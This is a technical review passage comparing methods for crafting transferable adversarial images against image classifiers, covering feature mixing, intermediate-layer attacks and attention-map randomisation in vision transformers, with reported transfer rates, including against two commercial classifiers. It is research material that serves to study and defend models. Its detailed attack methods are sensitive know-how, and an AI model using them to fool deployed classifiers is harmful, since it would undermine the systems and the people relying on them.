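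A perturbation with large interactions depends on many regions acting together on the surrogate's particular features. Randomly dropping or scaling features would disrupt these interactions in some iterations, so the attack would be more likely to keep changes that work more independently. This may be why Ghost Networks help. In an experiment on 50 images, among perturbations of equal length, those with larger interactions transferred less well between ResNets and DenseNets. Penalizing interactions during the attack also improved transfer, which is stronger evidence because it targets interactions directly.

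The proofs make substantial simplifications: they omit all terms beyond second order, ignore the sign and clipping operations, and assume that the perturbation hardly changes which units are active. The reduction in interactions also gives no particular reason to add noise to features rather than pixels, or to deep layers rather than shallow ones, because the twelve methods include momentum, RAP and Wu and Zhu's averaging over pixel noise.

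### Mixing with the image's own clean features

Diversifying High-level Features (DHF) changes features in a network's deeper layers and leaves the earliest layers unchanged. In *Diversifying the High-level Features for better Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that networks have more parameters than they need, especially in deep layers, so an attacker can vary the features there without spoiling the classification. When they masked a random 10% of the activations in the last sixth of ResNet-101's layers, accuracy hardly changed. When they masked half, accuracy was still 60%.

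This shows that the last layers tolerate a good deal of damage, but not that they tolerate more than the first ones, because the test always masked layers from the end of the network backwards and never damaged the early layers alone. When FAUG's developers added noise to one layer at a time, both the shallowest and the deepest layers of convolutional networks tolerated it well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also cite a finding from research on compressing networks that the loss is less sensitive to changes in a layer whose average second derivative is smaller, and they report that this average falls with depth. But those derivatives are taken with respect to the weights, whereas DHF changes the activations.

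At each altered layer, DHF mixes the current features $y^{adv}$ with the features $y$ of the clean image:

$$y^* = (1-\eta)\,y^{adv} + \eta\, y, \qquad \eta \sim U(0,\,0.2).$$

Rearranging gives

$$y^* - y^{adv} = -\eta\,(y^{adv}-y), \qquad y^* - y = (1-\eta)\,(y^{adv}-y).$$

Mixing at a layer removes at most a fifth of the displacement that has reached it, whatever the scale of the features. Even when the attacker mixes at many layers in succession, the features stay within the bound $K_l\epsilon$ of the clean ones. The mixed features may be unreachable, however, because a point halfway between two reachable points is not always reachable. Mixing has no effect at the first step because the image is still clean.

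DHF then replaces 10% of the activations with the mean of the features. The size of this change depends on how far each activation is from the mean, so $K_l\epsilon$ does not limit it. The replacement seems to matter less than the mixing. Transfer was low without mixing and rose steadily until the maximum η reached 0.2, while replacing up to 10% of the activations improved transfer only slightly.

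In the depth test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues altered a growing share of the layers, starting from the output. Transfer was lowest with no layers altered, rose as they included more, peaked when they altered the last five-sixths, and fell when they altered every layer. "High-level" is therefore a loose description, since the best setting in ResNet-101 alters all but about the first five or six of 33 residual blocks. The results suggest that applying DHF to the first sixth of the layers hurts transfer. They can't be used to rank the other layers, because a larger share means both more altered layers and shallower ones.

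Averaged over three surrogates and nine victims, the transfer rate with MI-FGSM was 45.2% without feature changes, 57.7% with Ghost Networks and 61.1% with DHF. On the vision transformer ViT, the rates were 23.0%, 28.0% and 35.2%.

Papers disagree on whether Ghost Networks help against defences. When Li and colleagues added Ghost Networks to the attack that won the NIPS 2017 competition, its average success rate against three leading defences from that competition rose from 33.6% to 39.6%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the same three defences with random resizing as the base attack, and found that Ghost Networks lowered the success rate by 16 to 20 percentage points on each, while DHF raised it on all three. The winning attack used eight surrogates at once, some of them trained on adversarial images, whereas Wang, Zhang and colleagues used one ordinary surrogate at a time. This difference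 might explain the conflict, but neither paper tests it.

### Mixing in features from other images

Clean Feature Mixup (CFM), an attack by Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, also uses clean features, but usually those of a different image. The attacker works on a batch of 20 images and stores their clean features in advance. During the attack, each chosen layer has a 10% chance of mixing at any iteration. When it does, the features $f_i$ of image $i$ become

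$$f_i' = (1-\alpha_i)\odot f_i + \alpha_i\odot f^{c}_{s_i},$$

where $f^{c}_{s_i}$ are the stored features of a random image from the batch and $\alpha_i$ contains a separate value between 0 and 0.75 for each channel. Byun and colleagues think of the stored features as competitors. An image's own clean features pull the classification back towards the true class, and another image's features pull it towards a different wrong class. To reach its target anyway, the attack has to rely on a wider range of features.

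CFM mixes features only at layers whose output is at most one-sixteenth the size of the input, which Byun and colleagues say usually means after two pooling layers. Halving height and width twice leaves one-sixteenth of the area, so in ResNet-50 the rule would allow mixing from roughly the first stage onwards. They exclude earlier layers for a different reason than DHF does. The attack randomly resizes the image at each step, which changes large, low-level feature maps a great deal, so mixing there could disturb the attack too much. They report no test of individual layers.

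CFM improved targeted transfer considerably. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average success rate on nine other convolutional networks was 44.0% for the baseline, 53.9% with variance tuning and 72.0% with CFM. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the rates were 4.9%, 9.7% and 32.9%. The baseline took 3.3 seconds per image, CFM about 3.7 seconds and variance tuning 19.8 seconds. Transfer from ResNet-50 to ViT stayed poor, at 4.3%.

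Byun and colleagues also varied what the attacker mixes in. The surrogate was a ResNet-50 trained on weak adversarial images, and the ten victims were hard to fool. Half of them were based on transformers. The average targeted transfer rates in per cent were:

| Features mixed in | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0 |
| The image's own clean features | 55.7 |
| Features of other images under attack | 59.2 |
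| Clean features of random images in the batch | 61.9 |

Most of the gain comes from mixing in the image's own clean features, as DHF does. Mixing in features from other images improves transfer further, even though these features are far from any that the attacked image could produce within the pixel budget.

### Permuting positions

An attacker can also rearrange feature values without changing them. *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks* (Wu and Luo, 2025) does this by either shuffling all positions in a channel or swapping each value with one of its four neighbours. Both methods keep the channel's mean and spread exactly the same.

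For full shuffles, Wu and Luo chose the fifth convolutional block, 30% of the channels and a probability of 0.2, so that about 6% of the channels change on average. For neighbour swaps, they chose the second block, 60% of the channels and a probability of 0.5, which comes to about 30%. They crafted images on ResNet-50 with I-FGSM at a budget of 8/255. Averaging their results by type of victim gives these transfer rates in per cent:

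| Attack | Seven convolutional networks | Four transformers | Three MLPs | All fourteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 34.3 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 20.1 |
| With random resizing | 55.4 | 11.0 | 15.3 | 34.1 |
| With full shuffles | 50.1 | 16.1 | 19.0 | 33.7 |
| With neighbour swaps | 60.4 | 25.5 | 30.8 | 44.1 |

The MLPs here are image classifiers built from fully connected layers. Wu and Luo report that full shuffles also beat every rival attack overall, but their printed averages don't match their individual results. Random resizing does slightly better when the averages are recalculated from those results.

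Wu and Luo's own results make it hard to accept their explanation that long-range connections produce the gains on transformers and MLPs. They reason that moving features around makes a convolutional surrogate behave more like these networks, which combine information from the whole image even in early layers. But a full shuffle creates far longer connections than a neighbour swap and transfers worse to every victim. Neighbour swaps are closer to a slight random distortion of the image, and they usually change little because neighbouring values in a feature map tend to be similar.

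Full shuffles worked better later in the network, while neighbour swaps gave steady gains across layers. Wu and Luo explain that later maps are smaller, so shuffling them does less damage to the overall structure. Their fifth block is probably the fifth of ResNet-50's 16 residual blocks, which is still in the second of four stages. It could also be the fifth convolutional group in the usual numbering, but that is the last stage, and a shuffle after it would have no effect because the network next averages each channel over all positions.

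### Is it the limit on the change that makes deep layers usable?

None of these attacks works only in the deepest layers:

| Attack | Layers altered | Evidence about depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost Networks | All blocks | No test of individual layers |
| DHF | Last five-sixths | Better than altering all layers |
| CFM | Roughly all after the first pooling layer in ResNet-50 | No test of individual layers |
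| Full shuffles | After the fifth block | Later layers better |
| Neighbour swaps | After the second block | Steady gains across positions |

DHF and CFM avoid the very first layers, where FAUG's additive noise worked best for most surrogates. Neighbour swaps work across a range of depths, but full shuffles, which change the features more drastically, work only in later layers. Limiting the change therefore doesn't seem to be what makes deep layers usable. It seems to matter at least as much in early layers, where the features still have a detailed spatial structure to destroy.

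The pixel budget also seems to be the wrong limit on feature changes, since CFM did best when it mixed in features from other images. The results better fit a looser limit, which is that activations stay at a scale the later layers can handle. Mixing keeps each activation between two values that real images produce, permuting reuses values from the same channel, and skip scaling changes a block's input by at most 22% in ResNet-50. All three stay within this limit, but Gaussian noise may not if σ is badly chosen.

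However, additive noise can also work in a deep layer if σ is well chosen. In the last stage of Visformer-S, FAUG's Gaussian noise improved transfer more than dropout did at the one dropout rate tested, so noise can help at that depth without a limit tied to the features.

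## Moving features on purpose and returning to pixels

An attacker can aim for a chosen feature displacement instead of adding random noise. The displacement must fool other networks, and some image within the pixel budget must be able to produce it.

### The Intermediate Level Attack

Larger perturbations generally fool more networks, but larger pixel changes are also easier to see. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) point out that a larger change at a hidden layer need not be more visible. Two images can both use the full pixel budget and still move the features at layer $l$ by very different distances. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) searches for an image that moves the features far in a useful direction.

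The attacker gets the direction from an ordinary attack. In the main experiments, ten iterations of an attack such as I-FGSM produce an image $x'$, and the change it causes at layer $l$ becomes the guide:

$$v = F_l(x') - F_l(x).$$

The attacker then starts again from the clean image and spends ten more iterations on

$$\max_{x^*}\; v\cdot\big(F_l(x^*)-F_l(x)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x^*-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

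This second stage uses the true label and the layers after $l$ only through $v$. The dot product grows with the length of the new displacement and with its alignment to $v$, so the attacker can give up some alignment for more length. Huang and colleagues accept this trade because $v$ is only a rough guide to what transfers. They also tried weighting length and direction separately, which lowered the victims' accuracy by about one more percentage point, but the best weight differed from model to model.

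They tested ILA on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 4/255 and ResNet-18 as the surrogate, giving every attack 20 iterations in total. These are the shares of images that each victim misclassified, in per cent, including the roughly 5% it gets wrong without an attack:

| Victim | I-FGSM | I-FGSM, then ILA | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM, then ILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet-18 | 55.6 | 72.5 | 66.2 | 69.4 |
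| DenseNet-121 | 54.2 | 72.3 | 64.9 | 69.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 41.4 | 64.2 | 54.9 | 62.3 |

Momentum improved the plain attack, but its images were slightly worse guides for ILA. ILA also fitted the surrogate less closely than I-FGSM did, since ResNet-18 still classified 7.6% of the ILA images correctly, compared with 3.3% of the I-FGSM images.

### Choosing the layer without the victims

Huang and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the layer that, unlike FAUG's tuning, uses only the surrogate. The attacker runs ILA once for each candidate layer and measures, at every layer $m$ of the surrogate, how much ILA has enlarged the original displacement:

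$$\frac{\|F_m(x^*)-F_m(x)\|_2}{\|F_m(x')-F_m(x)\|_2}.$$

This ratio can peak when plotted against $m$. The rule is to target the deepest layer for which a peak still appears. That layer is the end of the third of four stages in ResNet-18 and SENet-18, and the transition after the third of four dense blocks in DenseNet-121.

With I-FGSM as the starting attack, the rule picked the layer with the best transfer in all three networks. In GoogLeNet it picked a block near the output, but a much earlier pooling layer did better, by at most 1.3 points. Huang and colleagues found the rule by studying these same networks, so these results aren't an independent test of it.

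They attribute the good results in fairly deep layers partly to the guide. To estimate the direction that transfers best, they crafted a perturbation that fooled all four networks at once. The angle between the feature changes caused by this perturbation and those caused by I-FGSM shrank with depth, so I-FGSM is a better guide in later layers. When they used the four-network perturbation as the guide, ILA improved most in the early layers. A real attacker could not make that guide, because it requires access to the victim networks, but the result supports the idea that ILA does worse in early layers because I-FGSM is a poor guide there.

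ILA also treats the surrogate's decision boundary as a flat surface perpendicular to $v$. This approximation is more accurate in deeper layers, since fewer nonlinear operations remain. At the last layer it is exactly right for the surrogate but probably not for other networks, and Huang and colleagues think this is why transfer falls again near the output. To test this, they inserted three linear layers before the end of ResNet-18, with and without activation functions after them. Transfer fell less sharply with the activation functions.

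### From two stages to one

*Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020), which replaces ILA's single guide with a combination of several feature changes, notes that larger disturbances in the middle layers generally go with better transfer. The direction of the disturbance also matters. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found that ILA's final displacement on CIFAR-10 had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with its guide $v$, an angle of about 26 degrees. They gave the victim the same early layers as the surrogate so they could feed chosen features directly into the victim's remaining layers. A shorter displacement exactly along $v$ raised the victim's loss more than ILA's longer one did.

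A network with two pixel values and two features shows how the drift arises. Its first feature equals the first pixel value, and its second feature is three times the second pixel value. If the guide is $v=(1,1)$, ILA raises both pixel values by $\epsilon$, which moves the features by $(\epsilon, 3\epsilon)$. This displacement has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the guide. The longest permitted displacement exactly along $v$ is $(\epsilon,\epsilon)$, which is less than half as long.

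The attacker cannot simply multiply a good displacement by ten, because there may be no image within the budget that produces the result. Li and colleagues reverse the problem. In intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD), the attacker looks for an image whose feature displacement would already fool the surrogate if it were γ times smaller:

$$\max_{x^*}\; J\!\left(R_l\!\Big(F_l(x)+\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\big(F_l(x^*)-F_l(x)\big)\Big),\,y\right) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x^*-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

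With γ = 10, the later layers receive a tenth of the displacement during crafting, while the victim receives the finished image with the full displacement. The attacker searches only among permitted images, so the full displacement is one that a permitted image can produce. It points in the same direction as the reduced one, so the attack needs no separate guide. Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary attack. A very large γ is less reliable because the later layers are nonlinear, and a displacement that raises the loss may not raise it further when it is much longer.

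Like feature noise, ILPD changes only the later layers' contribution to the gradient. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps because an adversarial image usually fools the surrogate more than the victim, so a gradient taken at less altered features should be closer to the victim's. On ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, they found that ILPD made the surrogate's and victim's gradients more similar, especially after the first 20 iterations. By the hundredth iteration, it transferred 4 points better than I-FGSM. The victim's loss was also higher with ILPD than with ILA (4.54 versus 4.08), although ILPD moved the features less.

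The formula resembles DHF's mixing step, but ILPD shrinks the displacement by a fixed factor at one layer, whereas DHF removes a random share of it, a tenth on average, at each of many layers. If the layers otherwise passed the displacement on unchanged, 22 DHF steps would also shrink it about tenfold.

### ILPD's results and its hidden noise

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 8/255 and 100 iterations. They applied ILPD at the end of the second stage. These are some of the transfer rates in per cent:

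| Attack | Average over 13 victims | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.4 | 4.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 28.6 | 6.7 |
| I-FGSM with random resizing | 46.9 | 12.8 |
| ILA++, a later version of ILA | 47.0 | 13.8 |
| ILPD | 57.1 | 20.4 |

The gain depended heavily on the victim model. ILPD raised I-FGSM's success rate from 10.9% to 50.0% against an EfficientNet trained to resist attacks, but only from 9.1% to 11.4% against a ResNet-50 that was also trained to resist them.

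These results also involve random noise. Because the competing feature attacks randomly alter the clean image when they compute gradients, Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the clean image at each iteration to make the comparison fair. Its standard deviation was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 pixel levels, close to the best strengths for pixel noise. With ξ for this noise, the features entering the later layers are

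$$F_l(x)+\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\big(F_l(x^*)-F_l(x)\big)+\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\Big)\big(F_l(x+\xi)-F_l(x)\big).$$

At γ = 10, ILPD scales the adversarial displacement to a tenth of its size and the displacement caused by the noise to nine-tenths, so ILPD as tested is partly a feature-noise attack. Its noise has the correlations that pixel changes produce, the property that helped at the second layer in the defence experiments by Preble and colleagues. The main comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the noise and how much from the reduced displacement.

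Li and colleagues also varied γ, and every value above 1 improved on the baseline. The best value on ImageNet was 10, the largest they tried, and the best on CIFAR-10 was about 3.3. If they kept the noise during this test, raising γ above 1 also raised the weight of the noise above zero, so this test cannot separate the two effects either.

The choice of layer mattered little for ILPD. It averaged more than 53% on ImageNet at each of the first eleven positions in ResNet-50, from the initial layer to the middle of the third stage. At the first position it averaged 53.1%, higher than every competing attack in the main comparison. FAUG's results, by contrast, varied sharply with the layer.

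ILPD's curve may be flatter partly because ILPD adapts to the scale of each layer. It removes a fixed share of the displacement that the pixels have caused there, and its noise passes through the preceding layers and so scales with their gain, whereas FAUG kept σ fixed. The flatter curve is consistent with differences in relative strength causing much of FAUG's variation with depth, but ILPD differs from independent noise in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm this.

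### Several steps in feature space

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced the Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA) at ICML to address a weakness they saw in earlier feature attacks. Those attacks make many small changes to the pixels, but Liu and colleagues argue that the combined effect is essentially a single step in feature space.

The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) is a useful example. As Wang and colleagues describe it in their benchmark, the attacker masks random parts of the image, computes the gradient with respect to the features for several masked copies, and averages these gradients into a set of weights $w$. A large weight marks a feature that matters to the classification. The attacker then minimises the weighted sum of the features,

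$$\min_{x^*}\; w\cdot F_l(x^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x^*-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

The gradient of this sum with respect to the features is $w$ at every iteration. If the front part is linear near the image, a pixel change $\delta$ moves the features by $A\delta$. The gradient with respect to the pixels is then always $A^{\top}w$, and ten steps of 1.6/255 end where one step of 16/255 would. In a real network, $A$ changes a little as the image changes, so the pixel steps differ. But they are all meant to move the features in the same direction, which the attacker fixed at the start. ILA's objective has the same form, with its guide $v$ in place of $-w$.

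In P2FA, the attacker moves the features directly and several times, guided by feature importance, and then looks for pixels that reproduce the result. In its simplest form, such an attack starts from the features $z_0$ of the current image and repeats

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \beta\, w(z_k)$$

for $K$ steps of size β. Inverting the features then means solving

$$\min_{x^*}\; \|F_l(x^*)-z_K\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x^*-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

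Taking several steps accomplishes something new only if the importance $w(z_k)$ changes between them. With fixed weights, $K$ steps of size $\beta$ add up to one step of size $K\beta$. If the attacker remeasures importance at each step, the attack can shift to other features that still support the correct label once the most important ones have lost their influence.

This argument shows that earlier attacks use their iterations inefficiently, but a more thorough attack on the features may not transfer better. I-FGSM, for example, fits the surrogate more closely than FGSM but transfers worse. Liu and colleagues assume that different networks share their critical features, so the extra steps also damage features the victim model uses. If the importance scores instead reflect peculiarities of the surrogate, more steps could worsen the overfitting. The available evidence favours P2FA, which averages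 69.3% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, one of the highest scores among attacks on features.

### When no image has the chosen features

An attacker who moves features directly can easily push them outside the set of reachable features, which are the activations that some image within the budget can produce. Part of the displacement may lie in directions that no pixel change can create, and the rest may be larger than the budget allows.

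Take the linear approximation again and let $d$ be the displacement the attacker wants. Split it into $d_\parallel$, the part that some pixel change could produce if there were no budget, and $d_\perp$, the part perpendicular to everything pixels can do. Then

$$\|A\delta-d\|_2^2=\|A\delta-d_\parallel\|_2^2+\|d_\perp\|_2^2 .$$

The last term doesn't depend on δ, so it doesn't affect the pixels that the inversion produces. The unreachable part is therefore harmless after one feature step, but it may not be after several. The attacker measures the importance for the second step at features that already contain $d_\perp$ and that no image could produce. The later layers' response to such features may be a poor guide to how they respond to real images. Inverting after every feature step would make the measured importance more relevant to real images, but it would take more computation.

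The budget causes a different loss. In the network with two pixel values, any direction is possible and only length is a problem. Suppose the attacker wants to move both features by the same amount:

| Displacement wanted | Closest the pixels can get | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (ε, ε) | (ε, ε) | 1.00 |
| (2ε, 2ε) | (ε, 2ε) | 0.95 |
| (3ε, 3ε) | (ε, 3ε) | 0.89 |
| (10ε, 10ε) | (ε, 3ε) | 0.89 |

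If the target is too far away, the resulting displacement differs from the intended one in direction as well as length, because the first feature reaches its limit before the second. Beyond 3ε, inversion produces exactly the same displacement as ILA. Feature steps that look well aimed can therefore change direction when they are converted back to pixels. In a real network, inversion may also fall short because it is a difficult nonlinear search.

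ILA's guide comes from an actual image within the budget, so this problem arises only when the attacker tries to lengthen the guide. ILPD avoids unreachable targets altogether, although the reduced displacement it passes to the later layers may not correspond to any image.

Attackers could also drop the pixel budget and limit how far the features move instead. They can train a decoder, a network that turns features back into pictures. The decoder always returns a picture, though that picture's features may not exactly match the ones the decoder was given. The picture's colours and textures can change a lot, so the attack's transfer rate isn't comparable with that of an attack that changes each pixel value by at most 16/255. A high rate may come from the larger pixel changes rather than from working on features.

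### The best depth to target

*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a targeted attack, the feature distribution attack (FDA), which moves an image's features towards those of the target class. A small classifier, trained on the features at layer $l$, estimates the probability that an image belongs to that class. FDA changes each pixel by at most 16/255 to maximise this probability, without using the surrogate's own label scores.

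Inkawhich and colleagues ran the attack at layers throughout DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and tested the images from each network on the other two. Transfer peaked at an intermediate layer, probably in the third of four stages in ResNet-50. For a given surrogate, transfer varied by layer in much the same way on both victims. An attacker might therefore find the best layer by testing on a public network and then use it against an unknown one, though three convolutional networks are a small sample.

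At the best layers they repeated the test with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A second version of the attack also rewards a large displacement from the original features. The targeted transfer rates in per cent were:

| Surrogate | Victim | MI-FGSM | FDA | FDA with displacement reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | 1.4 | 15.5 | 29.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 2.2 | 18.1 | 30.9 |
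| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 2.9 | 12.6 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 15.9 |

The displacement reward roughly doubled the rates, although its weight in the objective was only one millionth. A term that small probably matters only late in the attack, when the small classifier is almost certain of the target class and its gradient nearly vanishes. The remaining steps can then move the features further. This fits ILA's premise that a longer displacement helps once the direction is right.

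Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the peak marks a change in what the layers represent. In their view, earlier layers have not yet formed the classes, while later ones process them in ways specific to the network. This is plausible, but the explanation is based on the curve, so the same curve cannot confirm it. Huang and colleagues' account, in which the guide improves with depth until the last layers become too linear, predicts a similar peak for ILA.

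Attacking several layers at once can work even better. A multi-layer version of FDA makes the image resemble the target class at several depths, including the output, and the resulting images tend to transfer much better than those made at one layer. But using more layers doesn't always help. TAP, an older untargeted attack, increases the displacement at all layers together without choosing a direction at each. When Huang and colleagues used its output as ILA's guide at a single well-chosen layer of Inception v3, the share of images that fooled Inception v4 rose from 78.5% to 83.7%.

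The best layers for displacing features are mostly later than the best layers for adding random noise. FAUG's noise worked best at ResNet-50's first convolution, where the features are still mostly simple local patterns. Moving features towards a class requires features that already distinguish the classes, whereas noise needs enough nonlinear layers after it to vary the gradient.

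## Random changes inside vision transformers

Most surrogates in the feature attacks above were convolutional networks, whose features change size from stage to stage. In a standard vision transformer, features stay the same size throughout. ViT-B/16's 197 tokens contain 151,296 numbers after every block, slightly more than the 150,528 values in the image. At least 0.5% of independent noise added after any block therefore lies in directions that pixel changes cannot produce, whereas this minimum varied widely between ResNet-50's stages. Depth may still matter for other reasons, and so may the place within a block where the randomness enters.

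### Where randomness can enter a block

The attention part of a block computes three lists of numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. With one token per row in the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, it then computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}}\right), \qquad Z = AV,$$

where $D$ is the length of a query. The entries inside the brackets are the attention scores. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the matrix $A$ of these weights is the attention map. Each row of $Z$ is therefore a weighted average of the values. ViT-B/16 does this in twelve heads at once, each with its own map.

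The earliest place an attacker can add randomness is the image patches. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack called PatchOut, which updates the perturbation on only a random subset of patches at each step. An attacker can also disturb the tokens between blocks, as FAUG does with Gaussian noise.

*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes random changes inside the transformer block. It drops whole attention heads, multiplies the attention scores by random factors, or mixes the output of the feed-forward part (the small network that processes each token separately) with a shuffled copy of itself. Cao and colleagues choose the strength of each change without using the victims, a precaution that FAUG's tuning lacked. They craft images on one altered transformer, test them on the other surrogates in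 unaltered form, and keep the setting that transfers best. They report beating the best earlier ensemble attack by 15.3 points on convolutional victims, but they also enlarge the steps and reweight the surrogates, so the randomness did not produce all of the gain.

If the attention scores are randomly changed before the softmax, each number in a head's output stays between the smallest and largest corresponding entries in the tokens' value vectors, however large the changes are. Gaussian noise added to the tokens has no such limit.

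An experiment without randomness suggests why the attention map is a promising target for random changes. By the product rule, a small change in $Z = AV$ is $A\,dV + (dA)\,V$. Wei and colleagues treat the attention map $A$ as a constant during the backward pass, which removes the second term from the gradient. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and I-FGSM as the attack, this raised the average transfer rate from 29.9% to 42.5%. They also divided the twelve blocks into three groups of four, and transfer fell as they let more groups pass gradients through their attention maps. The way one token's attention weights respond to another token therefore seems largely specific to the surrogate.

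### Diversified attention maps

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, alter the map in the forward pass instead. Forward Propagation Refinement (FPR) has two components. Attention map diversification multiplies every weight by its own random factor and applies a second softmax:

$$A' = \mathrm{softmax}(A \odot M), \qquad M_{ij} \sim U(1-d,\,1+d).$$

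For ViT-B/16, Ren and colleagues set $d$ to 25, so the factors range from −24 to 26. They call this more moderate than dropout, but it can change the attention maps drastically. If a token spreads its attention evenly, each of the 197 tokens gets a weight of about 0.005. Multiplying these weights by the factors gives products between −0.12 and 0.13, and the new weights stay within about 15% of the old ones. If the token instead gives one token a weight of 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly, the favored token ends up with more than half of the attention in about 31% of draws and with less than an average token in about 48%.

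The second softmax would flatten the attention map even without the random factors ($d = 0$), reducing the weight of 0.5 to about 0.008. Some of the benefit could therefore come from weakening the original attention pattern rather than from varying it between iterations. Testing $d = 0$ in the same blocks would separate the two effects.

Ren and colleagues also show that the second softmax passes on little gradient when the new weights are close to 0 or 1, so their method works partly like cutting the gradient through the attention map. This explains only some of the gain. In the same five blocks of ViT-B/16, cutting that gradient completely raised MI-FGSM's average transfer rate from 50.9% to 60.6%, while diversifying the maps raised it to 80.3%.

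### Averaged token embeddings

The other component, momentum token embedding, involves no randomness. If $E_t$ is the output of an attention or feed-forward part at iteration $t$, the attacker replaces it with

$$\hat E_t = \eta\,\hat E_{t-1} + s\,E_t .$$

For ViT-B/16, $s$ is 0.8 and η is 0.3. The current output has a weight of 0.8, the previous one 0.24 and the one before that 0.07, so older outputs have little effect. Ren and colleagues reason that the tokens carry errors while the attack is near a poor local optimum, and that averaging over iterations stabilizes them. If the attacker treats the stored outputs as constants, the formula also multiplies the gradient through every part by $s$ but leaves the gradient along the residual connections unchanged. An older attack on ResNets deliberately reduces the gradients through the corresponding parts, which makes it transfer better.

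Ren and colleagues tested the components separately on ViT-B/16, with MI-FGSM as the base and the usual budget. The average transfer rates in per cent were:

| Change to the surrogate | Six convolutional networks | Six transformers and hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| Dropout of attention maps | 58.9 | 55.8 |
| Diversified attention maps | 78.4 | 82.1 |
| Averaged token embeddings | 79.6 | 78.4 |
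| Both components of FPR | 83.8 | 84.7 |

Dropout did much worse than diversification. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the useful information lost when dropout removes a whole map. But the comparison favours diversification, because dropout was tested in the blocks where diversification worked best.

Averaging the tokens worked almost as well as randomising the maps, so a transformer surrogate can improve greatly without any random change. Each component alone added between 27 and 31 points, but the two together added only about 33. The averaging therefore seems to correct most of what the random maps correct.

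The benefit of FPR also overlaps with that of sampling around the image. Adding FPR to variance tuning, with five neighbours per step, gave 81.7% on the convolutional victims and 84.0% on the others, slightly less than FPR alone. FPR combined better with transformations that rearrange or distort parts of the image. With one that shuffles and rotates blocks, it reached 89.9% on the convolutional victims but only 84.8% on the others.

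### Transfer by type of victim

The column for transformers above includes two hybrids, Visformer-S and CoaT-T. Separating them gives these averages in per cent for MI-FGSM and FPR:

| Surrogate | Convolutional: MI-FGSM | Convolutional: FPR | Transformers: MI-FGSM | Transformers: FPR | Hybrids: MI-FGSM | Hybrids: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 50.2 | 83.8 | 55.7 | 88.1 | 43.4 | 78.0 |
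| CaiT-S | 58.7 | 85.8 | 65.5 | 92.3 | 54.9 | 86.2 |
| PiT-T | 62.6 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 63.7 | 49.4 | 67.3 |
| DeiT-B | 66.8 | 87.9 | 80.6 | 94.4 | 67.4 | 86.9 |

FPR improved transfer to convolutional networks at least as much as transfer to other transformers, so the benefit of changing the attention isn't limited to networks that use attention. Images crafted on the small PiT-T transferred better to convolutional networks than to transformers with either attack. Sharing an architecture therefore doesn't guarantee better transfer.

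Ren and colleagues also sent 50 images to each of two commercial classifiers. FPR fooled Baidu's on 86% and Aliyun's on 80%. The method from *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (2023), which suppresses extreme gradient values, fooled both classifiers on 78%, just one image fewer than FPR on Aliyun.

### Which blocks to randomise

FPR averages the tokens in all twelve blocks of ViT-B/16 but diversifies the maps only in the first, second, fifth, tenth and twelfth. Ren and colleagues removed these one at a time, keeping the averaging everywhere. The last row gives the result of averaging alone:

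| Blocks with diversified maps | Convolutional networks | Transformers and hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 83.8 | 84.7 |
| Without the first | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| Without the second | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| Without the fifth | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Without the tenth | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| Without the twelfth | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Five random blocks | 70.7 | 67.7 |
| None | 79.6 | 78.4 |

The second block mattered most, followed by the first and the last, while the fifth and tenth contributed almost nothing. Diversifying the maps in five random blocks did worse than changing none, by about 9 points on convolutional victims and 11 on the others. Adding FAUG's noise to a badly chosen layer caused the same kind of harm.

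Randomizing too many attention maps also weakens the attack. Diversifying all twelve blocks without averaging the tokens gave success rates of 47.0% on convolutional networks and 34.1% on transformers and hybrids, both below plain MI-FGSM. The softmax limits each head's output, but this evidently doesn't make the randomness safe at every depth.

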